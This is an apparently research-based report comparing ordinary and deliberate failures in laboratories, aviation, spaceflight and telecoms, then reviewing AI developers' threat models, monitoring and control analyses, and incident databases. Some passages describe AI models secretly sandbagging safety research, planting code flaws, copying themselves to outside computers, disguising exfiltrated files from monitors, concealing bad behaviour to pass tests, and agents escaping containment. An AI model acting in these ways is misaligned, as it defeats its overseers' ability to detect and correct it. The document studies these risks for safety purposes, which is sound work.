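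The main deliberate case from the same years is the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins died before prosecutors charged him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the laboratory had authorised the attacker to handle anthrax, so gloves, filters and careful procedures could not have stopped the attack.

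Adding the letters to the review's totals gives 331 infections and 13 deaths. The attack accounts for 7% of the infections but 38% of the deaths. These shares depend heavily on which cases are reported and counted. Many laboratory infections never reach a journal or a newspaper, and including the Lanzhou cases would cut the deliberate share of infections to about 0.2%. A count starting in 2002 would exclude the deaths from the letters. One going back to 1979 would include the anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people and would make accidents dominant again.

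### The Space Shuttle's changing odds

Spaceflight has no comparable record of attacks, but it has an unusually clear case of a risk prediction that engineers later recalculated. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA staff how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at about one in 100, and managers put it at about one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

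In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues at NASA (2011) used the agency's modern risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. They put the risk at around one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 by the end of the programme. For the early flights, the managers had therefore underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10,000, and the engineers by a factor of ten.

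The retrospective estimate may be somewhat high. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes before Challenger was only about 8%. NASA may have been lucky, or the later analysts may have been influenced by knowing about both disasters. But the managers' estimate fits the record much less well, since it implied only about a one in 4,000 chance of a loss in the first 25 flights.

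Neither Shuttle loss involved an attack. Before Columbia's last launch in January 2003, NASA had reasonably tightened security because the crew included Israel's first astronaut, but the Shuttle was lost to a hazard those precautions did not address. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing, and the Shuttle came apart on its return. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights.

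### When accidents become rare: airliners

Airlines have reduced accidents so much that deliberate acts can cause most of a year's deaths. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. That October, a bomb destroyed a Russian Metrojet airliner over Egypt and killed 224 people.

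IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted four fatal accidents and 136 deaths in 2015, which made the year look exceptionally safe. It left out the Germanwings and Metrojet crashes, which killed 374 people, because they were deliberate. With those two included, deliberate acts made up a third of the year's fatal events but 73% of the deaths.

Thirty years earlier, in 1985, roughly 2,000 people died on airliners. A bomb on an Air India flight killed 329 of them, and about 60 died when the hijacking of an EgyptAir flight ended in a botched rescue. Deliberate acts therefore accounted for about a fifth of the deaths. They killed almost the same number of people in both years, about 390 in 1985 and 374 in 2015. Their share rose because deaths from accidents had fallen by more than 90%.

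Comparing only these two years makes the trend look steadier than it is, and the counts use slightly different definitions. Attacks on airliners are so rare that the deliberate share of deaths can be well over half in one year and zero in the next, as it was in 2017. Still, better engines, training and air traffic control prevent accidents but do little to stop a bomber or a suicidal pilot. Unless security improves as fast as safety, attacks will make up a growing share of deaths even if they don't become more common.

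The Germanwings crash also shows that analysts can neglect a deliberate threat in the same way as an ordinary one. The co-pilot locked the captain out using a reinforced cockpit door, which airlines had fitted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop hijackers. Before that, in November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the aircraft in Namibia, killing 33 people. Investigators published this explanation within weeks, but most European airlines still let a pilot be alone in the cockpit. Doctors had judged the Germanwings co-pilot unfit to work, but nobody told the airline.

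Missiles have destroyed three more airliners since 2014:

- On 17 July 2014, a missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists in Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 and killed 298 people.
- On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176.
- On 25 December 2024, a Russian air-defence missile damaged an Azerbaijani airliner, which crashed in Kazakhstan with the loss of 38 lives.

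These 512 deaths are hard to classify. The crews fired the missiles on purpose, but probably none of them meant to hit an airliner. Iran's investigators said the crew near Tehran had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. From the airline's perspective this was an outside attack, even though it began with the missile crew's wrong setting.

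Routine decisions by people other than the missile crew put Flight MH17 within the missile's range. Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000. Dutch investigators found that 160 airliners crossed the area that day before the authorities closed it completely, and concluded that Ukraine had had enough reason to close it earlier. A ban on flights would have protected the passengers whether the crew fired on an airliner deliberately or by mistake.

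### Sabotage at Doel 4

Nuclear power has had far fewer known attacks than aviation, and the most expensive recent one involved no radiation. On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve that drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The valve was there so staff could empty the oil quickly in a fire. The turbine overheated and the plant shut down automatically. It stayed closed until December, and the press reported a cost of more than €100 million.

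Investigators suspected an insider because the valve was in an area closed to the public, but they have not publicly identified a culprit. The operator added cameras and barred anyone from entering certain areas alone. Those measures might also catch an honest mistake with a valve. Better valve labels would prevent a mistake but might help a saboteur.

No one was hurt at Doel, so the incident would not appear in a comparison based on deaths, and in a count of incidents it would be one entry among thousands of equipment faults. It matters mainly as evidence of what an insider could reach. The saboteur damaged the turbine but not the reactor, and the public record does not show whether this was because of the plant's barriers or the saboteur's intentions.

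### Telecom failures and the CrowdStrike outage

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of serious telecom incidents from national regulators. For 2021 it attributed 59% of incidents to system failures, such as faulty hardware or software, and 23% to human error. Although attackers are constantly trying to get into these networks, malicious actions caused only 8% of incidents, up from 4% the year before.

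ENISA's figures partly reflect what operators report. Most of the incidents are outages, and a spy who wants to listen to calls has reason to keep the network running. In 2024, US officials disclosed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telecom companies, an intrusion that would be unlikely to appear in a record of outages. Sabotage can also cause large outages in wartime. In December 2023, hackers disabled the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar, cutting off many of its 24 million mobile customers for days. ENISA's figures don't include the attack because Ukraine is outside the EU.

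The largest recent outage from an ordinary mistake began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from hackers. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike's checking tool had missed the error, and the company sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

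The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It is usually compared with a deliberate attack, NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017 and that spread around the world. The White House put NotPetya's cost at about $10 billion. The estimates cover different victims, so they can't establish which event was worse, but they do show that a careless update can do damage on the same scale as a state's cyberattack. The damage was so widespread largely because both spread through software that many organisations had installed.

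The table gives shares only where a record supports them. The airline figures come from a year chosen because attacks dominated it, and the laboratory figures combine a worldwide review with one American attack.

| Industry | Measure | Ordinary share | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical incidents, 1980–2001 | 167 incidents, 108 deaths | Not separated | Not separated |
| Chemical weapons disposal at Tooele | Estimated risk to the public from disposal | 0.8% from processing, 97.4% from earthquakes | Excluded |
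| Laboratories and anthrax letters, 2000–2021 | Infections | 93% | 7% |
| Laboratories and anthrax letters, 2000–2021 | Deaths | 62% | 38% |
| Space Shuttle, 1981–2011 | Two losses, 14 deaths | 100% | 0% |
| Airlines, 2015 | Fatal events | 67% | 33% |
| Airlines, 2015 | Deaths | 27% | 73% |
| EU telecoms, 2021 | Reported incidents | 82% | 8% |

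## What published AI threat models include and leave out

In their published accounts of severe risk, AI developers mostly concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and leave routine mistakes to general management. By contrast, the analysts who assessed the Tooele plant covered earthquakes and leaks and left sabotage to other agencies.

### The developers' frameworks

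Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's frontier safety framework. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
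- A misaligned AI system has enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including teams that develop AI.

None of these thresholds is mainly about mistakes by Anthropic's own staff, but two involve accidents. The third covers AI systems that could carry out such sabotage if directed towards it, "either deliberately or inadvertently". For the fourth, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody has accidentally trained dangerous goals into a model.

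Otherwise, the policy treats ordinary failures as a matter for management. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could catch a skipped step but not an ineffective procedure that everyone follows.

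OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Most ordinary failures aren't novel, and an operator's error isn't a capability of the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) addresses the company's "specific regulatory obligations". It has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Separate parts cover safety incidents, security, and who in the company is responsible for managing risk.

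Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. It also assesses each model's risks more broadly and decides explicitly whether they are acceptable. An analyst could raise an operational problem at that stage.

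All three companies organise their frameworks around what a model can do, which explains much of the gap even if they have no special interest in attackers. If an engineer switches off a safety filter, the risk goes up, but every capability test would still give the same result.

### The EU code and California's law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

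The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model to assess four systemic risks, the same four that OpenAI uses in its governance framework. The code also lists possible sources of risk, including unreliable performance, false statements and poor coordination between AI systems. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four, report serious incidents and promote a healthy risk culture. The AI Act's preamble mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. An analyst who follows the code therefore has good reason to consider ordinary failures, but does not have to write a scenario that begins with one.

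California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in carrying out either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

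Suppose a water company's agent misreads a unit and adds so much chlorine to the supply that 60 people die. No attacker was involved, the agent hid nothing, and the operators could have switched it off at any time. The death toll meets SB 53's threshold, but the conduct probably isn't on the bill's list, because an honest error is neither murder nor assault. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have counted conduct that amounted to a crime of gross negligence, which could have included some accidents.

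SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they govern their safety work and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both duties are relevant to ordinary failures.

| Document | Main risk categories | How ordinary operational failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Mostly a management duty, but accidentally directing a system towards sabotage and accidentally training dangerous goals into a model are paths to severe harm |
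| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Management duty |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Management duty |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, undermining human control | Management duty |
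| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Possible source of severe risk, and a management duty |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Management duty |

Published AI threat models include some ordinary failures, but they mostly lack scenarios in which an ordinary failure leads to a catastrophe. Developers use such scenarios to decide what to test.

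### How honest mistakes left Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic applies its policy in reports on particular models, and in 2026 it narrowed the threat model behind them. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, gave three reasons why a model might make a future catastrophe more likely: the model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them occasionally, or "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations".

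Two months later, the threat model in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview no longer covered the model's "honest mistakes", though it still included unintended harm that was a side effect of a misaligned action. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a significant safety risk with that model, but warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

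Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the newer threat model, from August, still leaves out honest mistakes, as well as sloppy code. Mowshowitz also relays an objection from AI risk researcher Nate Soares that a model could produce a misaligned system, without being misaligned itself, if it is careless when setting up other agents or training a successor. An honest mistake would then be the first step towards the scenario that Anthropic fears.

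Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that secretly underperforms in safety research, plants flaws in code or copies itself to outside computers, and has a section headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on LessWrong, finds the case against other pathways unsatisfying because it seems to rest on Anthropic's staff having tried hard to think of them. Mowshowitz adds that the company planned its defences with these eight in mind, so good results against them are weak evidence about a ninth. Everett and Dezfuli describe the same problem in spacecraft risk assessments. Anthropic doesn't set the risk from unlisted pathways to zero, but it has no long record of similar systems from which to estimate it.

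The August report also disclosed an ordinary failure, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for.

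Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people tested the model's limits, and 62 came from neither.

Anthropic had correctly identified this danger and built a barrier against it, but the barrier failed in operation. Similarly, the storage columns at Tokaimura could not prevent a chain reaction once workers stopped using them. An analyst who checked only whether the threat model listed biological weapons would have missed Anthropic's failure.

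### Why DeepMind's researchers set mistakes aside

Rohin Shah and co-authors at Google DeepMind gave an explicit reason for concentrating on adversaries in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They divided the risks from advanced AI into four areas, and the website *Risk Areas* gives the main driver of each:

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm | The user is an adversary |
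| Misalignment | The AI system does something it knows the developer didn't intend | The AI system is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several agents interact and cause harm, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

Shah and co-authors give the example of a mistake in which an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They accept that such mistakes will happen, but leave them out of the paper's scope. They expect normal engineering practice, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They also leave out structural risks, which they think call for different remedies, such as new norms and institutions.

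The argument is good because only an adversary will look for a way around a safeguard. Engineers can find a fault by testing, correct it, and expect the correction to hold until something else changes.

However, Shah's "mistakes" are made by the AI system, whereas humans caused the failure of Anthropic's filters. That failure doesn't fit any of the four areas well, since the safeguard could be missing without hostile contractors or unusual behavior by the model. The argument also assumes that companies apply good engineering practice. Anthropic's admission in April is evidence that a leading developer sometimes didn't, though it isn't evidence about Google DeepMind.

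Mistakes and misalignment can be hard to tell apart in practice too, because the difference depends on what the AI system knew. If an agent deletes a customer's files, an investigator has to work out whether it realised the customer wanted to keep them.

### Threat models that include malfunctions and organisations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary reliability failures, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. Bengio and colleagues consider AI agents especially risky because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. They conclude that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not by enough for many high-stakes uses.

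*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organisational risk as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and rogue AI. Using cases such as Challenger and Chernobyl, it argues that an AI developer could cause a disaster by accident even without malice or competitive pressure. It recommends a strong safety culture and several independent layers of defence. Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so people who worry about the most extreme scenarios don't necessarily overlook organisational risk.

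The MIT AI Risk Repository shows how often the wider literature describes unintended harm. Peter Slattery and colleagues collected lists of AI risks, made each risk a separate entry and coded whether the harm was intentional. In the first version, from 2024, they coded 37% of the 777 entries as unintentional and 35% as intentional, while the rest were ambiguous or unspecified. Those entries came from 43 documents. By 2026 the collection had grown to 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

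The near-equal split is evidence against the idea that AI risk analysts in general think only about deliberate harm. But it is based on a count of list entries, so a brief mention of faulty software has the same weight as a detailed account of a biological attack. "Unintentional" also includes biased decisions and pollution from data centres, so the share for operational failures must be lower than 37%.

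### What experts and large companies emphasise

To compare how severe the risks are, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the repository's 24 types of risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote and may then change their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), by late 2030. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses.

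Assuming no new safety measures, they expected the most severe harm from:

- AI with dangerous capabilities
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

Dangerous capabilities and competition tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance.

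This does not clearly support the developers' priorities, because the leading categories include accidents. Unreliable AI is a separate category and did not make the top five, but Saeri and colleagues defined "dangerous capabilities" to cover mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or a failure in the AI system. They described competition as dangerous partly because it could lead developers to release error-prone products. An expert mainly worried about a rushed release with a serious bug could have given both categories a high score.

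None of the 24 categories specifically covers mistakes by the people who run AI systems. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this matters, because people shown a tree with missing branches did not allow enough for what was missing. A version of the survey with a separate category for operating errors would test whether experts rate these errors higher when they are listed.

The survey's rankings are more useful than its percentages. Even with practical safety measures in place, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance. If those 18 had exactly a 10% chance each, the other six had 5%, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%. The true combined figure would be lower because the categories overlap, so one disaster could count under several. Even so, the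 experts clearly thought unintended harm could cause a catastrophe.

Large companies emphasise different risks than the experts and the frontier frameworks do. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to code whether each relevant passage acknowledged any of the same 24 risks, and people checked the result for every company and risk.

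Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 did the same. Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Of these, only weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud and scams, necessarily involve an adversary. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment.

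Big businesses are therefore not typically preoccupied with rogue AI. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed, so it can't be compared directly with the frontier frameworks. Companies can also manage risks without mentioning them in public, or mention risks they do nothing about. Saeri and colleagues measured the risks that companies acknowledge, which may be quite different from those on the companies' internal hazard lists.

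### Applying STPA to an AI agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius tested whether STPA, a safety engineering method, could find what these documents leave out. Leveson developed STPA from the theory that accidents are failures of control. Mylius started from an existing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case covered an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information.

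STPA has four steps:

1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. Here, the loss is stolen data, and the hazard is that the agent can send data out without anyone stopping it.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. A monitoring program can suspend the agent, for example, and it relies on logs of the agent's actions. A security team supervises the program and relies on its alerts.
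3. They consider how each command could be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a command, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
4. They work out why each of these unsafe control actions might happen.

The command to suspend the agent gives these results in a simplified example:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent uploads confidential files and the program doesn't suspend it |
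| Given when not needed | The program suspends the agent halfway through an urgent security repair |
| Given too late | The program suspends the agent after the upload has finished |
| Stopped too soon | The program lets the agent continue before anyone has reviewed the alert |

The first row could have several causes. The agent may have disguised the files, which a threat model about misalignment would cover. An engineer may have excluded some traffic from the logs for a test and forgotten to restore it. The program may have been trained on logs from an older tool and misread the new format. Or it may have detected the upload but sent its request for permission to suspend the agent to someone who had left the team. In the last three cases the agent wouldn't need to deceive anyone, so a test of its ability to deceive would not reveal the problem. The forgotten exclusion closely resembles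 the flag that disabled Anthropic's filters and logs.

Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommended it as a supplement to capability thresholds and model tests. Mylius also noted that no frontier developer had yet published a detailed structured method for finding hazards. For frameworks built around capability thresholds, the most useful additions are failures of feedback and timing, which can make a model more dangerous even if it hasn't crossed a threshold.

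The evidence is limited to one scenario. A better test would have several teams analyze the same system, some with STPA and some without, and then compare their lists with failures that happen later. STPA also produces long lists without probabilities, so it can help teams find causes they missed but not decide how much attention each cause deserves.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues tried to supply the probabilities in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Nuclear analysts begin with known parts, such as pumps and valves, and use records of how often those parts fail. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of parts, so Wisakanto's team begins with aspects of the system, including its capabilities, knowledge and available tools. Assessors then trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards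 from a harm to its possible causes, which may reveal paths they missed when working forwards.

The assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each path. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a tool combines the estimates into a report card. A developer using the method would have to consider paths outside its usual threat models and give a reason for any low rating, which another assessor could then challenge.

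The probabilities are still largely judgements. In the ASSURANCE project, experts' estimates for the same ammonia plant sometimes differed by a factor of 10,000 or more, although ammonia plants have existed for a century. AI assessors have less data, and the systems they assess may change within months. The method may therefore be more useful for getting people to write down paths and assumptions than for the total it produces.

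### Criticism from safety engineers, and the reply

A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil made a related complaint in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI. The engineer wrote that no major AI developer had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. Analysts in mature industries estimate this risk. The engineer puts the highest risk from a single source that a well-run US refinery routinely accepts at very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death a year. Anthropic now publishes ratings such as "low" and "very low", but outsiders can't compare these with a numerical limit like the refinery's.

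The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, which people notice in normal work, from hidden ones. A flat spare tyre, for example, can go unnoticed until the driver needs it. Safeguards are especially prone to hidden failures because people may rarely need them. The missing filters at Anthropic were a hidden failure for eleven months, since contractors' conversations on almost any harmless subject would have looked the same with or without them. The engineer fears that developers could create more hidden failures by training models to pass safety tests, since a model might learn to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

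This engineer takes dramatic scenarios seriously, so it would be wrong to cite them as a critic of such scenarios. In the article, the engineer cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%, argues that any mature industry would halt work at that level of risk, and calls for a ban on superintelligence. The engineer objects that developers accept too much extreme risk, and this objection would stand even if they handled every routine failure perfectly.

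Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of software systems, makes a broader criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which already covered malfunctions. Dobbe argues that adding human and organisational factors to a technical analysis isn't enough, because hazards arise from the way people, institutions and software interact. Heidy Khlaaf, who considers threat modelling a poor tool for finding AI harms, points out that engineers normally specify the conditions in which a system should work before they analyse its hazards. But developers sell general-purpose models for almost any use, so analysts have no agreed conditions to start from.

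Developers can reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic says this about its policy, which it wants to keep focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other concerns elsewhere. One practical reason for a narrow scope is that if a framework covered every software bug, staff might spend their time on frequent small problems and neglect a rare one that could kill millions. Companies already have engineers, security teams and incident procedures for routine faults.

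This is a good reason to leave out a chatbot that gives a wrong refund. It is a poor reason to leave out an ordinary failure that disables a safeguard against catastrophe. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests when it is running, but a wrong setting turns it off for 5% of traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 6% get through:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests it checks, but a wrong setting lets 5% of requests skip it. About 6% of harmful requests then get through. Improving the filter to block 99.9% would only reduce this to about 5.1%, whereas correcting the setting would reduce it to 1%. An attacker who discovered the gap would send every request through it, so the share that gets through could be much higher than 6%. In this case, an estimate of the risk has to include both how often ordinary errors occur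 and how well attackers can exploit them.

A framework could cover operational failures without listing every bug by requiring developers to measure how often each critical safeguard is running. Anthropic's policy already requires risk reports to describe noteworthy lapses in safeguards. But that requirement covers only lapses the company has found, and the flag that switched off the filters also switched off the logs.

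## What records of AI incidents show about causes

Williams and Yampolskiy examined 92 AI failures from a public database in 2021 and found malicious intent in only eight. About half of the AI incidents now on record are intentional. But most of the malicious ones are scams, while AI developers' threat models mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

### Public databases

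Most counts of AI incidents start from the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors review it and group reports about the same event. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 additions from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Atherton's roundup for the three months to January counted 108, and the next one 109. The database is growing faster, but Atherton notes that not all new entries describe recent events, so this doesn't show that AI is causing harm more often.

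The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that classifies 1,600 of these incidents. Arcola AI built the system, in which a language model reads the reports and chooses categories for cause, type of risk and severity. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, gives the most exact shares:

- 51% of incidents were intentional.
- 35% involved malicious actors. Among incidents reported in 2025, the share was 57%.
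- 22% involved failures or limitations of the AI system.
- 2% happened before the system's release.

Newer charts from the MIT AI Risk Initiative still put the intentional share at about half.

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents in the earlier version. They were about 27% of the whole collection, while all other malicious uses combined, including cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation, were about 8%. Deliberate harm is common in this record, but most of it is not the kind that developers' frameworks focus on.

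According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The second share can fall even if AI systems fail just as often. For example, if failures stayed at 50 a year while scams rose from 50 to 150, failures would drop from half of all incidents to a quarter.

The classifications by cause seem fairly reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately classified the same ten incidents and then agreed on answers. All eight language models tested matched the agreed answers on cause at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The reviewers' agreement on severity was only "fair", at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that weighting these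 incidents by severity will give less reliable results than just counting them.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that is harder to use for counting. Its entries come from news stories, with summaries written by AI. Two separate entries, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), overlap heavily. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes a reorganisation that harmed nobody. The monitor included it because losing the team might make future incidents more likely. The warning may be sensible, but counting it alongside break-ins would make the total hard to interpret.

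### Predicted and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares what developers and researchers expected to go wrong with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. The developers' expectations come from model cards, the descriptions published with models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The researchers' expectations come from 967 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Rao and colleagues sorted all three sources into the same categories, mostly with a language model.

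| Type of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, discrimination and toxic content | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

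System failures alone made up 37% of the developers' mentions but 24% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation. This is almost the opposite of the claim that threat models overlook ordinary failures.

The model cards are weak evidence about the leading AI companies, though. About 85% of the 64,116 risk sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Many of the rest were copied from one another, and the percentages count every copy. Mentioning a risk also isn't the same as predicting it. Rao and colleagues point out that social and economic harms develop slowly and rarely make the news, so researchers may be right to list them more often than they appear in the database.

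Intent can be compared more directly, because the tracker takes its causal categories from the repository described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). In the repository's first version, 35% of the predicted risks were intentional, compared with 51% of the incidents in the tracker. Researchers' lists therefore seem to include too little deliberate harm, although much of the gap could come from the 28% of predicted risks that had no clear intent. If half of those were intentional, the predicted share would be 49%. The comparison provides no evidence that researchers as a group overrate deliberate harm.

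### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Hardly any of the tracker's incidents happened before release, but many of the most serious cases that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training, testing or internal use, which outsiders would not normally hear about.

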